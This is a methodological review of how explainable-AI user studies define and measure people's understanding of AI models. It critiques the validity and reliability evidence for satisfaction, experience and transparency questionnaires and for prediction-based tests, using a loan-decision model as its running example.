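| Assessing | Judge when an output or some other part of the system is inadequate | She notices that the model held a debt against her that she never had |
| Predicting | Anticipate roughly what the system will do | She says whether the model would accept her neighbour |
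| Intervening | Change the input or the system to reach a goal | She finds a change to her finances that would get her the loan |
| Explaining | Give the causes of an output, or describe how the parts work together | She tells a friend how credit history and credit use combine |
| Designing | Specify a whole system that meets given requirements | A developer builds a loan model that meets set limits on accuracy and fairness |

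Speith and colleagues draw the clusters as a pyramid, with recognizing at the bottom, designing at the top, and intervening and explaining side by side. This order is only a tendency. For example, a computer scientist who knows nothing about lending might be able to explain exactly how the model reached a decision but not assess whether the decision was appropriate.

To predict what a system will do, a person reasons from the inputs to the result, whereas to intervene, she starts from the result she wants and works back to the inputs that would produce it. People can learn to predict a system just by watching its inputs and outputs, but intervening usually requires knowing which variables to change.

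The ability a study should test depends on what the user needs. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination has to assess whether the refusal was appropriate, while one who wants to succeed next time has to intervene. An auditor has to assess the model's statistics and predict whether it will keep treating groups fairly. Researchers have tested people on every cluster of abilities except designing, which Speith and colleagues think is too hard for most experiments.

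One objection is that abilities are not the same as understanding. An applicant may understand why the bank refused her but lack the words to explain it, or she may repeat the notice word for word without understanding it. Speith and colleagues reply that parroting doesn't count as explaining, nor lucky guessing as predicting, and that researchers can detect both with a careful test that has people rephrase the explanation or predict a range of hypothetical cases. This is reasonable, but it moves the difficulty from the definition to the test, since researchers still see only the answers. Speith and colleagues also reject self-reports as measures of understanding, because a rating cannot separate feeling that one understands from having the abilities.

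The philosopher Maya Krishnan has argued that researchers should skip concepts like understanding and check directly whether a system achieves goals such as fairness. A bank could, for instance, count how many rejected applicants succeed on their second attempt. But applicants might succeed because their incomes rose, so the count would not show whether the rejection notice helped. Speith and colleagues defend their approach on related grounds, arguing that it is hard to say what explanations contribute to the goal without a separate account of understanding.

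### Knowing that and knowing how

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) divides understanding into two types. Comprehension is knowing that something is the case, and a person can put it into words. Enabledness is knowing how to do something, and part of it may be impossible to put into words. Both types can range from shallow to deep.

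They illustrate this with a short computer program that prints the song "99 Bottles", counting down by one each time it repeats. A learner with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song. A learner with deep comprehension sees how the countdown eventually stops the program and notices that it will print "1 bottles" near the end. Shallow enabledness lets a learner change the starting number to 77, and deep enabledness lets her rewrite the program to fix the grammar.

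A person can have more of one type of understanding than the other. Native English speakers use "I am eating" and "I eat" correctly without being able to say why, while some foreign learners know the rule but still make mistakes in conversation. Buschmeier and colleagues think extreme mismatches are rare, because each type helps the other develop.

They describe this growth with the example of a customer applying for a loan on a bank's website. At first her understanding is shallow in both respects. The form has fields for her income, credit score and loan amount, which already suggests what the decision depends on. After a refusal, she asks the system what would have happened with a different income or a longer term. She learns that the inputs are not independent, and that small changes to several may work better than a large change to one. By trying more values, she gets better at predicting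 the decision.

Comprehension and enabledness do not always increase together, and Buschmeier and colleagues describe three ways learning can proceed. When a skill becomes automatic, enabledness deepens but comprehension may decline, because the person no longer has access to the steps. Someone who relies on outside help, such as commands copied from a colleague, may get better at a task without comprehending it any better. In other cases, comprehension improves in stages, some time after the skill does. A study that asks participants to explain their reasoning could therefore find no progress, or a decline, in people whose predictions are improving.

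Buschmeier and colleagues suggest testing shallow comprehension by asking people to summarize what they heard. For enabledness, they suggest tasks that resemble the ones in the explanation, followed by modified tasks to see whether the person can adapt. They concede that comprehension can be observed only through abilities, so a low score on a comprehension test may just mean that the person is bad at summarizing. There is also no fixed threshold for deep understanding, because depth depends on the subject and the person's goal. Knowing which three inputs to change may be enough for an applicant, but not for an auditor who has to decide whether to approve the model.

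### Mental models

Many researchers describe understanding as a mental model, a person's inner picture of how something works. In *Measures for explainable AI*, the psychologist Robert Hoffman and his colleagues made this idea central to evaluating explanations. As Speith and colleagues summarize their account, an explanation provides information, the information improves understanding, and understanding helps to achieve further goals. Hoffman and colleagues treat the user's mental model as something to evaluate separately from satisfaction, trust, curiosity and performance.

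A mental model can be shallow or deep, and a shallow one can be good enough. Stumpf, Teso and Daly compare a driver, who knows how to operate a car, with a mechanic, who knows how it works inside and can repair it (*Explainability in Focus*, report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, Germany).

Researchers assess a user's mental model by asking questions and comparing the answers with how the AI works. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* lists three common types: fact questions about terms, simulation questions about what the system will do, and articulation questions that people answer in their own words. These resemble recognizing, predicting and explaining in the abilities account, so the two accounts can lead to much the same test. But a correct prediction is part of understanding on the abilities account, whereas on the mental-model account it is only evidence of what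 the user believes about the system. A wrong prediction could then be more informative than a correct one, if it shows what the user believes instead.

### Does any of these definitions describe one quantity?

A single score for understanding makes most sense if understanding is one thing that people can have more or less of. The abilities account comes closest to this if the pyramid is strict, meaning that nobody has a higher ability without all the lower ones. A strict pyramid would allow only eight of the 64 possible combinations of six abilities. A researcher could then give each person a level and lose very little information, apart from whether someone on the fourth level could intervene, explain or do both.

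But Speith and colleagues acknowledge that the pyramid has exceptions. They hold that a person with more of an ability understands more, other things being equal, which doesn't settle who understands more if one applicant predicts better and another is better at finding useful changes. Some evidence also suggests that tests of different abilities are not interchangeable. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, describe a study by Arora and colleagues in which participants had to manipulate an input to change the AI's output. Their results on this task showed differences between conditions that a prediction task had missed.

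Comprehension and enabledness are defined as separate quantities, and one can rise while the other falls. To score a mental model, researchers must first decide how to count a person's beliefs. Two applicants may each hold seven correct beliefs out of ten, but if one is wrong about missed payments and the other about the meaning of "inquiry", they will make different mistakes.

Perceived understanding might be a better candidate, since a general feeling of having understood could influence every rating. But Stumpf and colleagues apply the term to the model, its outputs and the explanations together, and an applicant might find the notice clear but the model confusing.

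### Reflective and formative measurement

Whether understanding is one quantity affects which statistics make sense. In reflective measurement, one property causes all the answers. Three thermometers on a wall should agree because the room's temperature causes all their readings, and removing one doesn't change what the others measure. In formative measurement, the answers together form the property. Researchers often combine income, education and occupation into an index of socioeconomic status. A pay cut lowers a person's status without changing her education, and removing education from the index would change what it measures.

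Suppose a test for loan applicants has three items, each worth up to ten points. Applicants state what the notice said in item A, make predictions about other applicants in item B, and identify changes that would turn refusals into approvals in item C. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can rescale the scores so that each item has a variance of 1.

If a single property causes all three scores, people who have more of it should do better on every item. If each item has a variance of 1 and each pair correlates 0.5, the total has a variance of 3 + 6 × 0.5 = 6, and Cronbach's alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 3/6) = 0.75. Factor analysis finds one factor, on which every item loads about 0.71. Dropping an item lowers alpha to 0.67 and makes the total noisier, but the total still measures the same property.

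Now suppose A and B still correlate 0.5, but C correlates with neither. This could happen with the notice that listed missed payments and inquiries even though paying down existing credit would have helped most, because memorizing that notice doesn't help anyone choose the best change. The variance of the total is 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4, and alpha falls to 3/2 × (1 − 3/4), or about 0.38. Factor analysis puts A and B on one factor and gives C a loading of zero.

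The usual advice would be to delete C, since A and B alone have an alpha of 0.67. That is sensible if the items are reflective, because C evidently measures something else. But if they are formative, deleting C removes the skill that a rejected applicant needs most from the measure.

A total score can be reliable even when alpha is low. Suppose each of the three items has a retest reliability of 0.8, which leaves an error variance of 0.2 per item. If the errors are unrelated, they add up to 0.6, and the total, which has a variance of 4, has a reliability of 1 − 0.6/4 = 0.85. Alpha is only 0.38 because the formula in effect counts everything the items don't share as error.

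Researchers therefore have to justify a formative score differently, by showing that its items cover the whole property, that each item is reliable by itself, and that the weights make sense. Adding up the points counts a point for recalling the notice the same as a point for finding a useful change. An applicant with 9, 8 and 1 points on the three items gets the same total as one with 4, 5 and 9, although the second is probably more likely to get a loan next time.

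A more basic objection is that a formative total cannot be a valid measurement under Borsboom and colleagues' causal definition of validity. It may still be a useful summary, as a student's average grade is.

High alpha doesn't prove that the items are reflective, either. Buschmeier and colleagues think that comprehension and enabledness help each other grow, which they call bootstrapping. If recalling the notice helps people predict, and predicting helps them find useful changes, all three items could correlate 0.5 without a common cause. Researchers could test this by coaching some participants on item A alone. If their scores on B and C also rise, the items may be influencing each other, although the coaching might also have raised general understanding.

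A set of similar predictions about one model, or several ratings of how clear one notice was, can plausibly be reflective. A total that mixes recall, prediction and choosing changes is more likely to be formative. Stumpf and colleagues recommend analysing performance on individual questions rather than adding up correct answers, because questions differ in complexity and people show different patterns across them. This avoids assuming that the answers can be meaningfully combined. But a single question is a noisy measure, and making ten separate comparisons increases the probability of finding a significant result by chance.

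### What user studies have measured

Rong and colleagues examined 97 papers with user studies from the five years before their review. Of these, 38 measured participants' understanding of the model. Participants rated their own understanding in 22 papers and took a test in 25, and only nine papers did both. Eight papers checked whether participants understood the explanation itself, and 31 measured trust.

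The choice of measure may have affected the conclusions. Rong and colleagues list 11 papers that compared ratings of understanding with and without explanations, and eight found that explanations had a positive effect. They also list 11 papers that tested understanding, of which four found only positive effects, four found mixed results, and three found no benefit. Most of the papers appear in only one list, and the studies used different explanations and participants, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

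More recent reviews use other categories. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) analysed 82 user studies found in a May 2024 search. The reviewers classified each measure by its content, regardless of the name used in the study. Six studies measured understanding of the system's outputs, 18 measured understanding of the explanation, and 24 measured understanding of how the model behaves. Of the 82 studies, 33 measured at least one of these, and only two measured all three. The reviewers define each kind of understanding as an ability to interpret something correctly, but the quantitative studies they reviewed relied heavily on closed questions, such as agreement scales, and on users' behaviour.

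Understanding had an even smaller share in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), which counted 126 measurements of explainability in 100 studies. Ten concerned how understandable the explanation was, compared with 14 for usefulness and ten for satisfaction. Two more concerned simulatability, which normally means that a person can reproduce what the system does. But in one of the example items, users say whether they believe they could provide an explanation similar to the agent's, which is a rating of confidence. Apart from logs of clicks and viewing time, most of the measures were self-reports. Zhang and colleagues were counting measures of explainability, so they may have left out tests that researchers classed as measures of task performance.

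*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites an earlier review by van der Waa and colleagues, who found that many evaluations relied heavily on self-reported ratings of satisfaction, trust and confidence, and that this made it hard to compare explanation methods between studies.

Some studies now combine several measures. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) assessed understanding on four dimensions. Participants rated how well they understood the features (the inputs the AI used) and named the three they thought most important. The researchers compared these choices with a ranking from SHAP, a common method for estimating how much each input contributed to an output. A high score shows that the user agrees with SHAP, which is the same as understanding the model only if SHAP ranked the inputs correctly. The study's trust questionnaire also had a subscale called "Understanding/Predictability",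 so any comparison between understanding and trust would include something called "understanding" in both measures.

The Dagstuhl report treats this lack of consistency as one of the field's main problems. In a talk titled "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?", Simone Stumpf said that researchers lack consistent measures of how explanations affect people, including their understanding, satisfaction and trust. Timo Speith reported that 160 publications proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI, and that many of these properties had overlapping or synonymous names. He urged researchers to specify whether they mean understanding of the explanation, the output or the model. Stumpf and colleagues say that scales for self-reported understanding have received little attention, although questionnaires for satisfaction and trust exist. They recommend measuring both perceived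 and actual understanding, with a confidence rating for each question, to see whether users know how much they understand.

The share of studies that report reliability or validity is harder to establish, because the reviews by Rong, Donoso-Guzmán, Zhang and their colleagues sort studies by what they measured and how, not by whether they supported their scores with evidence. Rong and colleagues include Cronbach's alpha in their checklist for future studies, but they also describe studies that measured perceived understanding with a single statement, such as "I understand this decision algorithm", for which alpha cannot be calculated. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* reports that no validated instrument exists for measuring people's mental models of fairness metrics.

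Some papers omit even much simpler details. Suh and colleagues confirmed that 128 papers included a study with people, and 13 of those did not report the number of participants.

Many studies also have too few participants to establish a test's reliability. Among the 41 purely quantitative studies in the healthcare review, 21 had 16 participants or fewer. If 16 people take a test twice and their scores correlate at 0.70, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.89, so the test could be accurate enough to compare individual users, or most of the differences between their scores could be noise.

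## Studies that built questionnaires about explanations

A researcher who wants a better measure than a single statement such as "I understand this decision algorithm" can use a questionnaire that others have already tested. To build these questionnaires, researchers typically collected a few dozen statements, asked experts which ones to keep, had users rate some explanations with the rest, and checked whether the answers were consistent with one another. All of the questionnaires collect ratings, so they can measure at most perceived understanding, and most of them mix that with satisfaction, usefulness or trust.

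### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known questionnaire about explanations, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. The researchers searched the psychological literature for the attributes of a satisfying explanation and wrote nine statements. One is "I understand this explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works." Others are about whether the explanation has enough detail, seems complete, serves the user's goals, or lets the user judge when to trust the system. Although they define satisfaction as a feeling of understanding, only one of the nine statements mentions understanding.

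To check the content, they took the statements to a meeting of explainable AI researchers held by DARPA, a US defence research agency. The 35 people who responded marked each statement as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary for measuring satisfaction. The usual way to score such votes is the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

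Here N is the number of raters and n is the number who call the statement essential. The ratio is −1 if nobody does, 0 if half do, and 1 if everybody does.

Hoffman and colleagues included "useful" votes along with "essential" ones in n, which can turn a negative ratio positive. If 10 of the 35 raters call a statement essential, 15 call it useful and 10 call it unnecessary, Lawshe's ratio is −0.43 and theirs is +0.43. They report averages between 0.43 and 0.60 for different groups of raters. Raters choosing at random would pick "essential" or "useful" two times out of three, which gives a ratio of about 0.33, so 0.43 is a weak endorsement. The 0.43 average is also below 0.50, the critical value they cite, but they accepted it because their sample was fairly large for this kind of exercise.

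The developers dropped the statement that the explanation contains irrelevant details after many raters found it confusing. It was the only statement for which agreement lowered the explanation's score, so without it, someone who agrees with every statement gives the highest possible score.

Hoffman and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 but do not state whose answers they used to calculate it. If they used the 35 raters' votes, alpha only shows that raters who thought one statement was necessary tended to think the same of the others. The alpha is also inconsistent with the average correlation they report between items, 0.71. Eight items with that average correlation would have an alpha of about 0.95, and an alpha of 0.86 implies an average correlation of about 0.43.

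### Good explanations, bad explanations and "discriminant validity"

Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions. All eight were students or junior researchers at the institute where two of the scale's developers worked. Experts wrote a good explanation of each topic, and the researchers wrote bad ones that were sparse, included irrelevant details and got some facts wrong. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00.

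The paper reports a test result of F(1,6) = .455 with p < .08. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if explanation quality had no effect on the ratings. An F of 0.455 would mean a p of about 0.5. Assuming four people per group, the published means and standard deviations give an F of 4.55 and a p of 0.08, so the decimal point is almost certainly misplaced. Even with the corrected figure, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 27 points.

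An average of 42.75 is also too high for the scale used in later studies, which has eight statements with answers from 1 to 5 and so a maximum total of 40. It must come from a different version of the scale or a different way of adding up the answers.

Hoffman and colleagues call this a test of discriminant validity and conclude that the scale is valid. But they collected known-groups evidence, which shows that scores differ between groups or materials that ought to differ. The confusion is understandable, since a scale that separates good explanations from bad ones does "discriminate" in the everyday sense. However, the bad versions were worse in almost every way, so a single question about writing quality would probably have separated them too. To get discriminant evidence in Campbell and Fiske's sense, the researchers would have had to give the volunteers a second questionnaire on something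 else, such as trust, and show that people's scores on the two can differ.

### One scale in several wordings

*Measures for explainable AI*, the 2023 journal version, gives no validation figures in the section that presents the scale, so researchers who take the scale from there may not realise how little it has been tested. The wording has also changed, and the first statement now reads "From the explanation, I know how the [software, algorithm, tool] works," so users rate their knowledge of the system instead of their understanding of the explanation. A loan applicant who understands her rejection notice but not how the loan model works should agree with the old wording and disagree with the new one.

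Other researchers have also changed the statements. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, translated eight statements into German and adapted them to a "machine learner". Their 196 participants had seen either accuracy percentages for an image classifier or a visualisation of where it was uncertain. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, used their own wording of eight statements with 20 people who had tried explanation tools in a machine learning program.

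The two versions differ most in the statement about trust. Participants in the German study rated whether the explanation let them know how trustworthy the system was, while those in the other study rated whether it let them judge when to trust it and when not to. A user can know that a model is right 90% of the time without knowing which cases it gets wrong.

Both papers support their wording only with alpha, which was 0.746 in the German study and 0.74 in the smaller one. With eight statements, these values imply an average correlation of about 0.27 between statements, which is weaker than the original alpha of 0.86 suggests. In a sample of 20, the confidence interval for alpha is also wide, from about 0.5 to 0.9.

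Half of the participants in Abarca and colleagues' study were machine learning novices and half were experts. The novices rated the explanations somewhat higher, though this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.08), and the experts were more critical of the explanations' detail and completeness. If experts do give lower ratings because they expect more from an explanation, the scale is not invariant across groups, and someone who understood the model better could give the explanation a lower score.

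### The XAI Experience Quality Scale

Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024) followed more of the standard steps in developing the *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*. They wanted to evaluate a whole exchange with an AI system, such as a conversation in which a rejected applicant asks several questions. They started with 33 statements from earlier instruments, including the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, added seven about interaction, and edited the 40 down to 32.

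Thirteen experts in explainable AI then rated how relevant each statement was. The content validity index of a statement is the share of experts who rate it somewhat or extremely relevant, and the usual minimum is 0.78. Wijekoon and colleagues lowered the minimum to 0.75, which let in four statements that 10 of the 13 experts considered relevant. They ended up with 18 statements. The average index was 0.88, slightly below the recommended 0.90, and the experts were unanimous about only four statements.

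For the pilot study, 238 people took the role of a student choosing courses or a person applying for welfare, and watched a video of an exchange with an AI system. Some saw a good version, and others saw one with little variety, explanations that didn't suit the user's questions or knowledge, and nothing to encourage the user to engage. Everyone then rated the 18 statements from 1 to 5. Some of the statements must have been hard to rate, such as "The experience helped me make more informed decisions," because the participants had watched a video without making any decisions of their own.

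The paper again uses the term "discriminant validity" for the comparison of good and bad versions. This comparison provides much stronger known-groups evidence than the result from the eight volunteers. The good versions averaged 71 points out of 90 and the bad ones 58 (p ≈ 10⁻⁹).

However, the difference is probably smaller than the paper suggests. Wijekoon and colleagues report a Cohen's d (the difference between the means divided by the within-group standard deviation) of 1.76, but the p value from their t-test implies a d of about 0.8. They also trained a classifier to guess from a person's 18 answers which version that person had seen, and it was right 63% of the time. Guesses based on the total score alone should be right about 81% of the time if d is 1.76 and about 66% of the time if d is 0.8, so the classifier's accuracy is much closer to what the smaller value predicts.

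### What an alpha of 0.956 shows

The XEQ Scale has an alpha of 0.956, which Wijekoon and colleagues interpret as strong internal consistency. The alpha is this high in large part because the scale has many statements. Five statements with the same average correlation between them, about 0.55, would have an alpha of 0.86.

The paper also wrongly describes alpha as a measure of how far all items measure the same construct. Suppose nine of the statements were about understanding and nine about trust, with correlations of 0.70 between statements on the same topic and 0.40 between statements on different topics. Alpha for all 18 statements would be 0.955, even though the two constructs would correlate at only 0.57.

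A high alpha shows that a person's total would change little if the developers replaced these statements with others of the same kind. The total is therefore a precise measure of whatever the answers have in common, which might be perceived understanding, a general liking for the system or a readiness to agree. Agreement with any of the 18 statements counts in the system's favour, so the scale cannot distinguish people who liked the exchange from people who agree with most things. Even the bad versions averaged 3.2 per statement, slightly above the neutral point.

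Factor analysis yielded one dominant factor. The statement that the experience answered all of the user's "explanation needs" loads on it most strongly (0.84), and "The experience has improved my understanding of how the AI system works" loads most weakly (0.59). The factor accounts for about a third of the variance in answers to the latter statement (0.59 squared), so the total score is a poor guide to how much people felt they had learned about the AI.

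Wijekoon and colleagues also claim four dimensions: learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement. They assigned each statement to a dimension by consensus, fitted a model with four factors, and took loadings above 0.5 as confirmation. But they do not report how well the model fits, how strongly the four factors correlate, or whether four factors describe the answers better than one. Eight loadings are greater than 1, so they cannot be the usual correlations between a statement and its factor, which makes the meaning of the 0.5 cut-off unclear.

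The developers recommend scoring each dimension separately so that designers can see what to improve. But the learning score includes the statement "The experience helped me build trust in the AI system." A designer who sees a low learning score might add more explanations even though users had understood the system well enough to distrust it.

Wijekoon and colleagues repeated the questionnaire with some participants after four weeks but did not compare its scores with any other measure. They explain that no earlier scale measured the same construct, and that the closest one had supplied some of their statements. That may excuse the lack of convergent evidence, but they could have gathered discriminant evidence with a usability or trust questionnaire, and 238 participants were enough for a reasonably precise correlation.

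### Questionnaires with common ancestors

The closest earlier scale was the System Causability Scale, which Andreas Holzinger and colleagues published in 2020. Its ten statements are modelled on a usability questionnaire that its author called "quick and dirty". *Measures for explainable AI* describes the scale as covering the quality of the explanations and the user's satisfaction with them. According to Wijekoon and colleagues, its validation consists of one small pilot study in medicine.

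Even so, developers of at least three later questionnaires borrowed from it, and most also used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. If two of these questionnaires correlate highly, that may be only because they contain reworded versions of the same statements.

One of the studies that borrowed material is a survey by Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), described in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. In it, 286 people answered multiple-choice questions with advice from a virtual agent. Seven groups saw different kinds of explanation for the advice, and an eighth saw none. Afterward, everyone rated 30 statements from 1 to 7. Some statements were negated versions of others, which should reduce the effect of people's tendency to agree with whatever they read.

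Silva and colleagues used a factor analysis of the answers to shorten the questionnaire to 14 statements with three factors, which they named transparency, usability and simulatability. The alphas were 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81, and were similar when the researchers recalculated them on random thirds of the sample. This shows that the alphas did not depend on a few unusual participants, but not that the same three factors would appear in new data. They left validating the short version to future work.

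The paper cites the survey's correlation of 0.56 with a trust questionnaire as support for its validity, and notes that the two share no statements. But participants completed both questionnaires in the same sitting, so some of the correlation may be method variance. Without a second measure of understanding, we also cannot tell from the correlation whether the survey tracks understanding more closely than trust.

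Participants who saw no explanations still had to rate statements such as "The explanations were useful," and their average total was 158 out of 210, or 5.3 per statement. People who saw the probability of each answer as their explanation averaged only 145. Of the seven kinds of explanation, only one scored significantly higher than no explanation. The group without explanations may have taken "explanations" to mean the agent's suggestions. Either way, a high score on this survey doesn't show that an explanation helped someone understand the agent, since people gave high scores without seeing one.

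### The Feature Understandability Scale

The best evidence on internal structure comes from *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* by Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025). They have people rate a model's inputs one at a time, because an applicant cannot understand "rejected because of low character" without knowing what "character" is. They drew some of their first statements from the System Causability Scale and others from a 12-item questionnaire on explanation quality, which Giulia Vilone and Luca Longo had also developed with psychometric methods.

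Six experts, two small focus groups and 89 pilot participants commented on the wording. Their comments are evidence on response processes, which the other developers mostly lack, and they led to changes. For example, the researchers removed statements about whether "others" would understand an input after the focus groups objected that they had no way of knowing.

Next, 1,440 people each rated three of nine inputs, such as debt, credit score and body mass index. Half of the sample was used to find the factors and the other half to confirm them. The final scale has eight statements for numerical inputs and nine for categorical ones, with two factors in each version. On the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.90 is a common minimum, the two-factor models scored 0.97 and 0.99, compared with 0.68 and 0.88 for single-factor models.

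The first factor includes statements such as "I know what this feature represents" and is a plausible measure of perceived understanding. The second has three statements about the user's opinions of the model: whether it should use the input, whether the input is important, and whether the input's influence is fair. During development, Rossberg and colleagues rejected a focus group participant's suggestion to ask about fairness and bias because it was unrelated to understanding, yet the final scale includes a statement about fairness. Someone who knows exactly what a postcode is, and objects to its use in mortgage decisions for that reason, would get a lower total score than someone who had never thought about it.

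The same data show that people can distinguish understanding from approval. The published correlations between statements give heterotrait-monotrait ratios of about 0.44 for numerical inputs and 0.69 for categorical ones, both well below the usual limit of 0.85. This is evidence of discriminant validity, although it compares ratings only with other ratings. It is a good reason to report the two factors separately and to use only the first as a measure of perceived understanding.

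People who give high ratings may not understand the inputs. Rossberg and colleagues define understanding as grasping a concept well enough to explain it adequately to someone else, but their participants never had to explain anything.

### Scales for transparency

Some questionnaire developers measure transparency instead of understanding. Tim Schrills and Thomas Franke's Subjective Information Processing Awareness scale measures how well users feel they can perceive, understand and predict the way a system processes information. The part about prediction still measures perceived understanding, because users rate their ability to predict without making any predictions.

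Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach make the same distinction explicit in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (2026). They criticise earlier questionnaires for covering only explanations, and for treating completeness as a virtue when users often don't want a complete explanation. Their statements begin "It seems transparent to me" and continue with, for example, how the product works, why it behaves as it does or what personal data it uses. A parallel set begins "It should be transparent to me," so researchers can compare how much transparency users want with how much they feel they have.

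In the first of three studies, 191 people rated a washing machine, YouTube and an AI chatbot on 21 statements. Alpha was 0.94 for perceived transparency and 0.97 for the need for transparency. The developers chose statements partly by statistics and partly to keep a range of topics. This preserves the scale's content better than selecting for the highest alpha. For example, they kept both statements about data because earlier studies had found that users particularly care about personal data. In the other two studies, 23 user experience professionals assessed the scales and 73 people used them after interacting with a robot.

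Like the XEQ Scale, the TechTra Scales have no reversed statements. Hein and colleagues argued that such statements make a questionnaire harder to use and can add variance of their own. They also asked participants to rate how well they understood the term "technology transparency". The average was 6.1 out of 7, but this is limited evidence of understanding because participants didn't also say what they thought the term meant.

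The table below compares the questionnaires with the requirements for a measure of understanding.

| Questionnaire | Statements | People who rated something with it | Requirement with the most support | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | 8 in most later studies | 8 in the original study | Content, though the scoring of the votes was lenient | No published factor analysis in the original study, and wording that varies |
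| XEQ Scale | 18 | 238 | Content, for the quality of an exchange as a whole | No comparison with any other measure |
| Survey by Silva and colleagues | 30, or 14 in the short version | 286 | Internal structure, provisionally | No test of the short version in new data |
| Feature Understandability Scale | 8 or 9 | 1,440 | Internal structure | The total mixes understanding with approval |
| TechTra Scales | 21 at first, about half of them in the final version | 191 in the first study | Content, for perceived transparency | No measure of actual understanding, as the developers acknowledge |

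### A trust questionnaire under a larger test

Research on trust shows how much can change when other researchers retest an established questionnaire. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a scale for trust in automation in 2000, and researchers have used it widely since, usually adding the answers into one score. It is also the validated trust questionnaire that Silva and colleagues checked their survey against.

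In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested the scale with 1,485 people who had observed a self-driving car or chatbot that was either trustworthy or untrustworthy. In the answers, trust and distrust formed two factors rather than one, and a person can have a good deal of both. For example, a loan officer may rely on a model for ordinary applications and be wary of it for unusual ones. If she agrees with both the trust and the distrust statements, her total is in the middle of the scale, the same as for a colleague with no opinion.

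Averaging an applicant's ratings of the notice and the model could hide a similar split. Of the explanation questionnaires above, only the Feature Understandability Scale has had a test of comparable size. Its developers ran that test themselves, on data they had collected at the same time as the data they used to find the factors.

### Why developers use ratings

The developers have good reasons for using ratings despite these problems, including cost. Silva and colleagues accept that it may be better to evaluate each system with its own users and tasks, but consider this far too expensive to do for every model and use. A questionnaire takes a few minutes, while a good prediction test requires new cases and an answer key for every system.

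Another reason is that the same statements can be used for many systems. Hein and colleagues designed their scales to work for washing machines as well as chatbots, and argue that this should discourage researchers from altering the statements for each study. Wijekoon and colleagues plan to collect XEQ scores for more than 100 AI systems and rank new ones against them, counting the top 10% as excellent. This would be very convenient for a regulator, but it requires users of different systems to interpret the statements and answer options in the same way. If welfare applicants expect little from a computer and doctors expect a lot, a mediocre system for welfare applicants could rank above a good one for doctors.

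The questionnaire developers' best argument is that users' experience of an explanation matters in itself. Hein and colleagues point out that people's sense of how transparent a product is affects whether they trust it and want to use it, and that too much information can overwhelm them. A bank that sends an accurate notice still has a problem if most applicants feel they learned nothing from it, and a prediction test might not reveal this.

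The argument doesn't apply to claims that users understand the AI. Hein and colleagues note that people may feel no lack of transparency even when they don't understand what a technology is doing. They therefore state that their scales cannot determine whether a product gives users an accurate mental model, and that to find that out, researchers need to ask questions that test users' knowledge.

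## Tests in which users predict or describe what the AI does

Most tests of users' knowledge of an AI use one of the formats below. The sample items are for a hypothetical loan model with ten inputs. The chance level is the average score from guessing.

| Test | Sample item | Score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Will the model accept or reject this applicant? | Share of predictions that match the model's output | 50% if the model accepts half of the cases |
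| Counterfactual simulation, by predicting | The model rejected her. Would it still reject her with one missed payment fewer? | Share of predictions that match the model's output | 50% if half of the changes flip the output |
| Counterfactual simulation, by editing | Change one input so that the model would accept her | Share of edits that flip the output | The share of random edits that would flip it |
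| Factual quiz | Do more credit inquiries raise the risk score: yes, no, or does it depend? | Share of correct answers | 33% with three options |
| Ranking of features | Which three inputs counted most? | Number of inputs named that are in the true top three | 0.9 out of 3 |
| Free description | How does the model decide? | Coders compare the answer with the known rule | Close to zero if the coders are strict |

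### From the learning phase to the score

Forward simulation usually starts with a learning phase. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had students study 16 film reviews or personal records and the model's output for each, then predict its output for 16 or 32 new ones. The students then studied the same 16 examples again with explanations and repeated their predictions. The score was the change in accuracy between the two rounds.

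In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues object that people may do better in the second round because they have had more practice. They recommend giving each person only one version and comparing groups. Researchers still use two rounds, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which tests the explanations that language models give of their own behaviour.

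In counterfactual simulation, users predict the model's output for a changed input. Hase and Bansal showed students a review, the model's classification of it and an altered version of the review. In one item, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." The model classified both as positive. Three of six predictions were correct before the students saw either of two kinds of explanation, and five of six were correct afterward.

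*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also uses the term for predictions about a changed input, but other researchers use it for a harder test in which users make the change themselves. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, told participants to change one property of a wine or a mushroom as little as possible so that the model would classify it differently. With one kind of explanation, participants did this successfully for 43.6% of the wines. The chance level for this task isn't 50%, so that result isn't necessarily worse than guessing. To find the chance level, the researchers would have had to make random changes and count how many flipped the output.

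Their score also does not account for the size of the change. In simulations, users who overshot the threshold by a wider margin succeeded more often. On a loan test scored this way, an applicant could do well by tripling her income in every answer, even though that would be useless to her as advice.

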